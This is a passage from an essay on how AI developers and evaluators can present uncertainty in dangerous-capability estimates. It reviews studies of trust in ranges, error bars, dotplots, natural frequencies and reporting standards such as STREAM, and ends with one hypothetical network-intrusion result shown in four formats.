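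Rules for combining experts' judgments can also produce absurd results. The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh gave the example of two doctors, one 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and the other 99% sure that the patient has concussion, who each allow a 1% chance of a brain tumour. Combining their judgments with Dempster's rule makes a tumour certain, because it is the only diagnosis both consider possible. Yager's rule instead treats all of the conflict as ignorance. Lohn acknowledges that the choice between such rules is an important weakness.

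Readers may have more trouble with plausibility than analysts do. In everyday English, "a plausibility of 0.5" sounds like an even chance. When there is no evidence either way, belief is 0 and plausibility is 1, so a journalist could accurately report that a catastrophe was "100% plausible" and badly mislead readers. Readers also can't always treat belief and plausibility as the ends of a probability range, because that interpretation can fail when experts conflict. Lohn knows of no earlier use of these measures for AI risk, so probably nobody has tested how policymakers understand them.

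A single probability is still the better guide for a decision that has to be made today, because it can go straight into a comparison of costs and losses. But it doesn't show how much of it is guesswork. Under Lohn's rule, weights of 0.2 and 0.5 with 0.3 uncommitted give the same 29% as weights of 0.29 and 0.71 with nothing uncommitted. More research might greatly change the first 29% but not the second. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* takes the criticism further and urges readers to examine the pathways and assumptions behind seemingly precise claims of catastrophe. That objection also applies to belief and plausibility, which come from judgement too and which Lohn calls "attempts to quantify the unknowable".

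### Rating the strength of the evidence

A simpler option is to publish a probability and rate the evidence for it in words. Medical researchers use a system called GRADE, which has four levels of certainty, from high to very low. A rating of "low" means the true effect may differ substantially from the estimate, in either direction.

Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2021) tested ratings of evidence quality in *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception of public health information about COVID-19*. They showed 2,140 Americans a graphic about how well eye protection prevented infection. Compared with people who saw no rating, those who read that the evidence was of low quality trusted it less, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and thought eye protection less effective, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. People who read that the evidence was of high quality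 responded much like those who saw no rating.

People who expect a treatment to do little until proven otherwise are right to lower their estimate of its effect when the evidence is weak. But the same habit could mislead readers of a risk report, because weak evidence that a model is safe is no reason to think it safer. The response to unrated evidence is more worrying, because a developer that omits the rating gains trust it has not earned if people treat a bare claim as well supported.

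The ratings also need careful wording. METR's October judgement would read "Risk: low. Strength of evidence: low." A hurried reader might take both as reassuring, though the second is a warning. "Weak evidence" would avoid this. Unlike Lohn's weights, a rating can't show where experts disagree or how much they don't know, but it takes far less effort to understand.

### Preferring known odds

Even readers who understand an imprecise estimate may dislike it. Daniel Ellsberg described this tendency in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). One urn contains 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another contains 100 balls in an unknown mixture. Most people prefer to draw from the urn with known proportions, whether red or black wins the prize. No single probability can explain both choices, because a person who thinks red has less than an even chance in the unknown urn must think black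 has more. Economists call this preference ambiguity aversion. In Lohn's terms, people favour a bet with a belief of 0.5 over one with a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1.

People's preference for known odds over unknown ones depends heavily on whether they compare the two. In *Ambiguity Aversion and Comparative Ignorance*, Fox and Tversky (1995) asked students what they would pay for a chance to win $100 on a random draw. Students who priced both bets offered an average of $24.34 for the one with known odds and $14.85 for the one with unknown odds. Students who priced only one bet offered nearly the same for either, $17.94 for known odds and $18.42 for unknown odds.

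Professionals show the tendency too. In *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better Than Conflicting Expertise?*, Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011) found that American insurers charged more to cover a loss when its probability was uncertain than when it was known. For floods and hurricanes, the insurers usually charged more when experts gave conflicting precise figures than when the experts agreed on a range. If this carries over to AI, a panel's conflicting estimates may alarm readers more than an agreed range of the same width.

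People generally avoid ambiguity about unlikely losses but often welcome it about unlikely gains. A small chance of catastrophe may therefore seem worse when it is vague than when it is precise, while a small chance of an enormous profit may seem better.

A policymaker who reads "between 0.1% and 5%" and demands more safeguards than for a firm 1% may have understood the range perfectly and prefer not to gamble. The policymaker misreads the range only if they report 5% as the developer's estimate. But Fox and Tversky's result suggests that readers will judge an honest range most harshly when it appears beside a rival's single number, which gives a developer a reason to leave its own range out.

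## Which formats have been shown to help readers

Nobody appears to have randomly assigned readers to different presentations of the same dangerous-capability estimate. That experiment would show directly how a system card should present the estimate. For now, advice has to rest on studies of how people read other kinds of numbers. Psychologists have used official statistics to test whether publishing a range makes readers trust the publisher less, and other researchers have compared ways of charting bus arrivals, hurricanes and temperatures.

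### What a range costs in trust

In the 1990s, Johnson and Slovic studied how people respond to ranges in estimates of health risk. Some people took a range as a sign that the agency behind the estimate was honest and competent, while others took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. The agency generally came across as honest, but this did not seem to offset people's doubts about its competence.

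*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments with 4,249 people in all. In the first, 1,122 people read about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. One group saw only a figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. A second also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000), and a third was told instead that there was "some uncertainty" and that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

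In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries. Their text said that about 17% of people in their seventies who caught Covid-19 needed hospital care, and the range was 10% to 34%. The table gives average trust on seven-point scales.

| What people saw | Trust in the figure, 2020 | Trust in the source, 2020 | Trust in the figure, 2023 | Trust in the source, 2023 |
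|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure alone | 4.52 | 4.55 | 4.28 | 4.67 |
| Figure with a range | 4.31 | 4.58 | 4.13 | 4.61 |
| Figure with a vague statement | 3.51 | 4.19 | 4.02 | 4.55 |

Across their four online experiments, van der Bles and colleagues estimated that adding a range to a figure lowered trust in it by 0.15 standard deviations, and adding a vague statement of uncertainty lowered it by 0.55. If trust follows a bell curve, 56% of people who saw the figure alone trusted it more than the average person who saw it with a range did. For the vague statement, the share was 71%. If there were no effect, it would be 50%.

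Trust in the figure and trust in its source changed by different amounts. The range had no clear effect on trust in the source (0.03 standard deviations), while the vague statement lowered it by 0.21, well under half as much as it lowered trust in the figure. That drop in trust in the source was significant in only the first of the four online experiments, and Kerr and colleagues found it in their 12-country survey but not in a second study of 2,309 people in Britain. This pattern is reasonable, since uncertainty justifies relying less on a number but not thinking badly of the people who calculated it.

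Trust also depended on how the uncertainty was written. When van der Bles and colleagues wrote that unemployment had fallen "by 116,000 (range between 17,000 and 215,000)", trust in the figure did not drop significantly. It dropped by about half a point when they left out the best estimate or replaced the range with "±99,000", although "±" did not clearly lower trust in a later experiment on migration. "An estimated 116,000" did not lower trust either, but only because readers did not notice that "estimated" expressed any uncertainty. So METR's format, a best estimate followed by a range, has the best support of those tested.

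A range may keep readers' trust partly because they pay it little attention. In the second study by Kerr and colleagues, people who read of 555 deaths a day with a range from 439 to 698 thought the number was no more uncertain than people who saw 555 alone did. When Van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of a range, readers' sense of how uncertain the figure was hardly changed. If people read METR's charts the same way, an estimate with an interval from 5 to 66 hours would seem about as uncertain to them as one with an interval from 11 to 13 hours.

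The results held outside the laboratory. Van der Bles and colleagues arranged for BBC News to show visitors different versions of a live article on unemployment, and 1,531 visitors answered questions about it. Those who saw "3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" judged the figure slightly more uncertain than those who saw 3.9%, but trusted it and the statisticians just as much. In the experiment on migration, people hostile to immigration trusted the figures less but reacted to the uncertainty in the same way as everyone else. That is encouraging for a subject as divisive as AI, though people's worldviews can still affect which end of a range they believe.

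The vague statement in these experiments resembles Anthropic's "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". If the results carry over, that wording reduces trust in the company more than a judgement interval would. But a developer has a commercial interest in the product it is assessing, unlike the statisticians who estimate unemployment, and readers may see its ranges as either candid or evasive. Kerr and colleagues cite a study of Covid death forecasts in which people who saw a range expressed less trust in scientists than people who saw a single number.

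### Charts

System cards often show test scores as bars with error bars on top. Correll and Gleicher (2014), in *Error Bars Considered Harmful*, asked people online to judge how likely various outcomes were from charts like these. People judged a value inside the coloured bar more likely than one equally far above its top, which psychologists call within-the-bar bias. They also tended to treat values within the error bar as possible and values outside it as impossible. Both errors were smaller with gradient plots, which fade as values become less likely, and with violin plots, which get narrower.

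Within-the-bar bias would tend to make readers underestimate a model's score on a dangerous-capability test. If a model scores 55%, give or take ten points, a reader with this bias finds 48% more believable than 62% because 48% lies inside the bar. Developers could avoid this by plotting a point instead of a bar, as METR does.

Kay and colleagues (2016) devised the quantile dotplot for a study called *When (ish) is My Bus?* The chart divides a forecast into equally likely outcomes and draws a dot for each, so readers can find a probability by counting. If three of 20 dots fall before 8:05, the bus has a 15% chance of coming before then. The variance of people's probability estimates was about 1.15 times as large with smooth curves as with dotplots, so the typical spread was only about 7% smaller with dotplots.

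The benefit was clearer when people had to act. Fernandes and colleagues (2018) paid participants according to how well they timed their trips to the bus stop. With 50-dot plots, their choices earned 97% of the best possible expected payoff, five percentage points more than with no information about uncertainty. Participants did less well with written intervals, and their results varied with the interval shown.

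Comparisons between two quantities are harder to chart because separate error bars do not show how often one exceeds the other. Hullman, Resnick and Adar (2015) tested hypothetical outcome plots, which are animations that show many possible results in succession, one per frame. People judged how reliably one quantity would exceed another much more accurately with these plots than with error bars or violin plots. For most questions about a single quantity, animation made little difference.

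METR could use an animation to show the gap between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each frame would show both models' time horizons from one random draw of tasks. Viewers would see the two rise and fall together and could count how often Opus 4.5 had the longer time horizon. A printed system card could give that count instead.

A chart can also mislead readers by accurately showing the wrong kind of uncertainty. Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman (2020) compared two kinds of interval in charts of an experiment's results. One showed the uncertainty in each group's average, and the other showed how widely individual outcomes varied. People who saw the intervals for averages overestimated how much the treatment helped and were willing to pay more for it than people who saw the other kind.

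Results from uplift trials could mislead readers the same way. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, and individual scores within it have a standard deviation of 13 points. The 95% interval for each group's average would extend less than one point either side of that average, while individual scores would spread about 25 points either side. A reader who sees only the narrow intervals may think that nearly everyone with the model outperforms nearly everyone without it, whether or not that is true.

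Studies of American hurricane forecasts show that changing a graphic can replace one error with another. The "cone of uncertainty" marks where the centre of a storm is likely to go, and it widens because forecasts are less accurate further ahead. Broad and colleagues (2007) found that many people in Florida misread it during the 2004 season, for instance by assuming they were safe just outside its edge. In later experiments by Ruginski and colleagues (2016), people who saw the cone tended to think that the storm would grow. Showing a set of possible tracks instead reduced that error. But Padilla and colleagues (2017) found that people then thought a place was in more danger if one of the lines passed through it, although the lines were only a sample of possible tracks.

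Forecasts of time horizons often have a similar widening band. Readers could think that outcomes outside the band are impossible. If they see a set of sample curves instead, they might focus on whichever curve crosses a date they care about.

Readers sometimes do not realize that a graphic shows uncertainty. *Decisions With Uncertainty* (Joslyn and LeClerc, 2013) discusses experiments in which people saw a forecast of the day's highest temperature with a bracket around it showing the likely error. About a third read the top of the bracket as the daytime high and the bottom as the night-time low, even with a key beside it. This mistake was much rarer when the same numbers appeared as text. A reader could similarly take METR's "5.3 to 66 hours" as the range of job lengths a model can handle, rather than as the uncertainty in METR's estimate.

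Stating uncertainty can still serve people better than giving a single number. Joslyn and LeClerc (2012) asked students to decide whether to salt the roads on each of a series of winter nights. Students who saw the probability of freezing made better decisions than those who saw only the predicted temperature, and they trusted the forecast more. Perhaps stated uncertainty increases trust when people use forecasts repeatedly and see how they turn out, which readers of a risk report almost never do.

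The best chart depends on what readers use it for. When Kale, Kay and Hullman (2021) compared eight chart designs, the ones that led to the least biased estimates of an effect's size did not lead to the best decisions.

### "3 in 100"

Many risk experts recommend frequencies, such as "3 in 100", over percentages. The best evidence for this comes from one kind of task, combining several facts into one probability. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995) gave 60 students problems such as how likely a woman with a positive mammogram is to have breast cancer. The students reasoned correctly 16% of the time with percentages and 46% with natural frequencies, which count cases within one imaginary group. A later meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs (2017) also found a large advantage for natural frequencies, though the averages were much lower, at 4% and 24%.

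The earlier calculation about "cannot rule out" is easier in this form, because readers don't need Bayes' rule to follow it. Of 100 hypothetical new models, 10 have a dangerous capability. The developer says "cannot rule out" for 9 of those 10 and for 18 of the 90 models without the capability. Of the 27 models described this way, 9, or one third, have the capability.

The case for frequencies is weaker for a single probability. *Presenting and communicating uncertainty*, a guide for British government analysts, reports no clear preference between "10%" and "1 out of 10" and advises analysts to use whichever format their readers are familiar with. It also warns that some people take "1 in 100" to mean that researchers studied only 100 people.

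Frequencies can also make a danger more vivid than an equivalent percentage does. Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000) asked clinicians whether to discharge a psychiatric patient. Of those told that 20 of every 100 similar patients would commit an act of violence, 41% refused. Of those told that similar patients had a 20% chance of committing one, 21% refused. Both groups read the number correctly, but the clinicians given the frequency may have pictured 20 violent patients.

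The size of the group used to express a risk also affects how readers judge it. Yamagishi (1997) found that people rated a disease that killed 1,286 people in 10,000 as riskier than one that killed 24.14 in 100, although the second is nearly twice as deadly. A developer that wrote "1 in 1,000" for one danger and "20 in 10,000" for another would risk making the second seem more than twice as likely as the first.

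A writer who uses a frequency has to say what it counts, such as 3 in 100 attempts, attackers or models, while "3%" can leave this unclear. Frequencies work well for a success rate that evaluators have measured over repeated runs, but less well for the chance that a single model has an ability, because "20 in 100 models like this one" requires an imaginary population of similar models.

Readers can misread a number that lacks a label they understand. *Supporting Informed Self-Disclosure* (2026), a study of software that estimates privacy risks, describes a display that included "k = 100", meaning that about 100 people fitted the details somebody had posted. One participant took it as a 100% chance of identification, and another as the highest possible risk score. But a larger *k* means a lower risk of identification, because more people fit the details.

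### Experiments on messages about AI risk

The closest experiment on AI concerns chatbots that people consult about their health. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, randomly assigned 500 American adults to five groups. One group saw only the standard disclaimer quoted in the title. The other four read a series of cards about specific risks, each with an example conversation and an explanation of what was wrong with it. These four groups differed in whether their cards were general or about health, and in whether the cards came with an explanation of how language models produce such errors.

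The cards lowered trust in chatbots for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, a drop of 0.45 standard deviations. Cards about health lowered trust more than general ones did. Explaining the mechanism had at most a small further effect, which was not statistically significant.

However, people who read the cards were no more confident about deciding when to rely on a chatbot than the disclaimer group. The averages were 3.85 and 3.97, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who knew more about AI reported more confidence after reading about the risks, but this result came from one of 15 exploratory tests, so it needs to be replicated.

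Zhou and colleagues measured how confident people felt, but not whether they relied on chatbots at the right times. Someone who becomes less sure of their judgement may also have learned something. Still, the result suggests that developers should not judge a warning by how much it worries readers. A policymaker could finish a risk report more worried about a model but no clearer about what to demand of its developer.

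Two other experiments are related, but neither compared ways of expressing uncertainty about AI capabilities. *RiskRAG* (2025) compared standard model cards with a redesigned report on an AI model's risks. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) tested which arguments persuade people rather than how they read an estimate. Experts in that study read one of four randomly assigned texts, three of them warnings about technology and one a magazine article that avoided the subject of existential risk.

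The missing experiment would be cheap by the standards of AI evaluation. Researchers could show several hundred policymakers, journalists or members of the public the same finding in different formats, then ask what the evaluators had tested, how likely the model was to succeed in practice, and whether further tests could change the answer. These questions would have right and wrong answers, unlike those in the studies of trust.

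### What reporting standards require

A format can help readers only if the developer publishes the uncertainty in its estimates. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) wrote *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for doing this, in consultation with 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. It covers benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities and has 28 criteria, and a report can earn full, partial or no credit on each.

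Under STREAM, a developer must report a confidence interval or similar measure with each score, and for full credit must also state how many times it ran the test. The developer should say which scores would be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the capability, and whether it chose those scores before seeing the results. Other criteria cover uncertainty that confidence intervals don't capture, such as how the test differs from the real threat, how hard the evaluators tried to draw out the model's ability, what evidence would have changed their conclusion, and whether they disagreed about that conclusion.

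STREAM (McCaslin and colleagues) includes sample wording for a mean score of 47.3% over ten runs, with a 95% interval from 42.1% to 52.5%. This is about the width expected from variation between runs alone, using the standard deviation of 8.2 points from another of its examples. But a different set of questions could also have changed the score. If the test had 48 questions, as in one of the other examples, and the model always passed some and always failed the rest, the margin from the choice of questions would be about 14 points either way instead of 5. STREAM lets evaluators choose which measure of uncertainty to report, so a report could earn full credit with either interval.

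NIST, the American standards agency, also distinguishes between a model's accuracy on the particular questions in a test and its accuracy on all questions of that kind. Its intervals are wider for the second. On one set of hard science questions, some pairs of models may differ significantly in the first but not in the second. A reader who wants to know what a model can do outside the test needs the wider interval.

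STREAM measures only the quality of the reporting, so a developer could meet every criterion while describing a poor test. Readers would then be able to see that the test was poor.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM, which they had helped write, to three reports from spring 2025. No test in Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met more than 5 of 19 applicable criteria, even counting those met only partly. The best-documented tests in the reports on OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 met 11 of 20 and 11 of 23, respectively.

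All three companies had used some version of the same virology test. Only Google gave labelled confidence intervals for it, but Google left out human experts' scores, which the other two included. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores to Google's chart of six tests, Gemini was ahead of the experts on three and plausibly level with them on the others. The original chart showed only that the model had somewhat outperformed earlier Gemini models.

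OpenAI's report shows how correct scores can mislead readers about progress. It gives o3 and its predecessor, o1, the same 59% on a version of the virology test with one correct choice per question. On a harder version, where a model had to find every correct choice, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier version may have been unable to detect the improvement, and a confidence interval would not have revealed that.

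None of the three reports specified what evidence would have changed its conclusion. Zvi Mowshowitz made much the same complaint about Mythos 5.2 in 2026, so the omission persists. But Reed and colleagues examined only three reports, which they picked partly for their detail, and had the impression that reporting was improving.

Later reviews find similar weaknesses but do not score uncertainty separately. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* concludes that the card overstates how far outsiders can verify its contents, and finds comparable limitations in cards from OpenAI and Google. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticises developers' uplift studies for small samples, missing control groups and inconsistent methods. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) adds that assessments by OpenAI's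 and Anthropic's expert testers had no control groups or statistical thresholds set in advance. That criticism does not apply to the two companies' trials with GPT-4 and Opus 4, which had comparison groups. Changing the format cannot help an assessment that lacks a comparison group, because it has no measured uplift to put a range around.

Results in other areas of AI often lack ranges too. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) examined 28 sets of results from tests of AI hiring tools and found that 21 gave only single numbers. It also notes that no standard exists for reporting uncertainty from lack of knowledge.

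The European Food Safety Authority's *Reporting uncertainty analysis* goes further. Except in some routine cases, it requires the authority's assessments to list the sources of uncertainty, explain how the assessors evaluated and combined them, and show where they relied on data and where on expert judgement. An AI developer that followed this rule would have to list, next to an interval like METR's, most of the omissions that METR discusses in separate notes.

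AI companies face some obligations of this kind in the European Union. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives them a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it must estimate when they will have a model in a higher risk tier than any they have now. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions and uncertainties. They include these estimates in a document for the EU's AI Office, so a regulator will see the uncertainty even if the public does not.

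### One result in four formats

Suppose a model tries once to break into each of 40 simplified computer networks and succeeds on 6. The evaluators have not tested it on a real target, which would be better defended. They could report this result in several ways.

When a report gives only **a single number**, such as "The model succeeded in 15% of attempts," readers can't tell whether the model succeeded 6 times in 40 or 600 times in 4,000, and they may treat the figure as exact. They may also take 15% as the chance that an attack on a real company would work. Writing "6 of 40" would take no more space and would at least show how small the test was.

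Evaluators can report **a number with a range**, such as "The model succeeded in 15% of attempts (95% confidence interval 7% to 29%)." The range treats the 40 networks as a sample of similar ones and shows how much the result might change with a different 40. This format can lead readers to apply the same range to real networks, where the success rate could be close to zero because those networks are harder, or above 29% if an attacker had much better tools than the evaluators.

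The guide for British analysts warns against presenting such a range as a final result when it leaves out large known uncertainties. The evidence on trust, however, supports giving ranges. A developer can follow the guide and still give a range by stating what the range applies to.

**A probability word.** Readers of the sentence "The model is unlikely to break into a network" can't be sure what number "unlikely" stands for. They may also think that an attacker would probably fail. That is true of one attempt on one simplified network, but an attacker who tried ten such networks, with a 15% chance on each, would have about an 80% chance of getting into at least one (1 − 0.85^10). The sentence also leaves out that the estimate comes from a test and that the test was easy.

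The dotplot below includes a note on what was not tested. Its 20 dots represent equally likely values for the model's success rate on networks like those in the test, assuming the evaluators initially considered every rate equally plausible.

| Success rate on simplified networks | 20 equally likely values |
|---|---|
| 5–10% | ●● |
| 10–15% | ●●●●●● |
| 15–20% | ●●●●●●● |
| 20–25% | ●●● |
| 25–30% | ●● |

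*We tested only networks that are easier to break into than a real one. The dots do not show how often the model would succeed against a real target.*

Five of the 20 dots are above 20%, so readers can see that there is about a one-in-four chance that the true rate on simplified networks is that high. They can also see that the middle values are more likely than the extremes, which a bare range does not show. But some readers may take the dots for 20 attempts, or for 20 attacks that succeeded at different rates. Nobody has tested how often readers make these mistakes with an estimate like this one.

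The sentence below the plot probably helps readers more than the dots do, and it could accompany any of the other formats. The British guide recommends putting the two or three most important caveats first and explaining why they matter. It also warns that people who pass a result on may repeat only the central number.

An official inquiry found that the British government's 2002 dossier on Iraq's weapons did not convey clearly enough the intelligence analysts' warnings about the limits of their evidence. Van der Bles and colleagues mention the dossier in their 2019 review of research on uncertainty.

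Evaluators can make a caveat harder to drop by putting it before the number in the same sentence, as in "On networks easier to attack than real ones, the model succeeded in 6 of 40 attempts."
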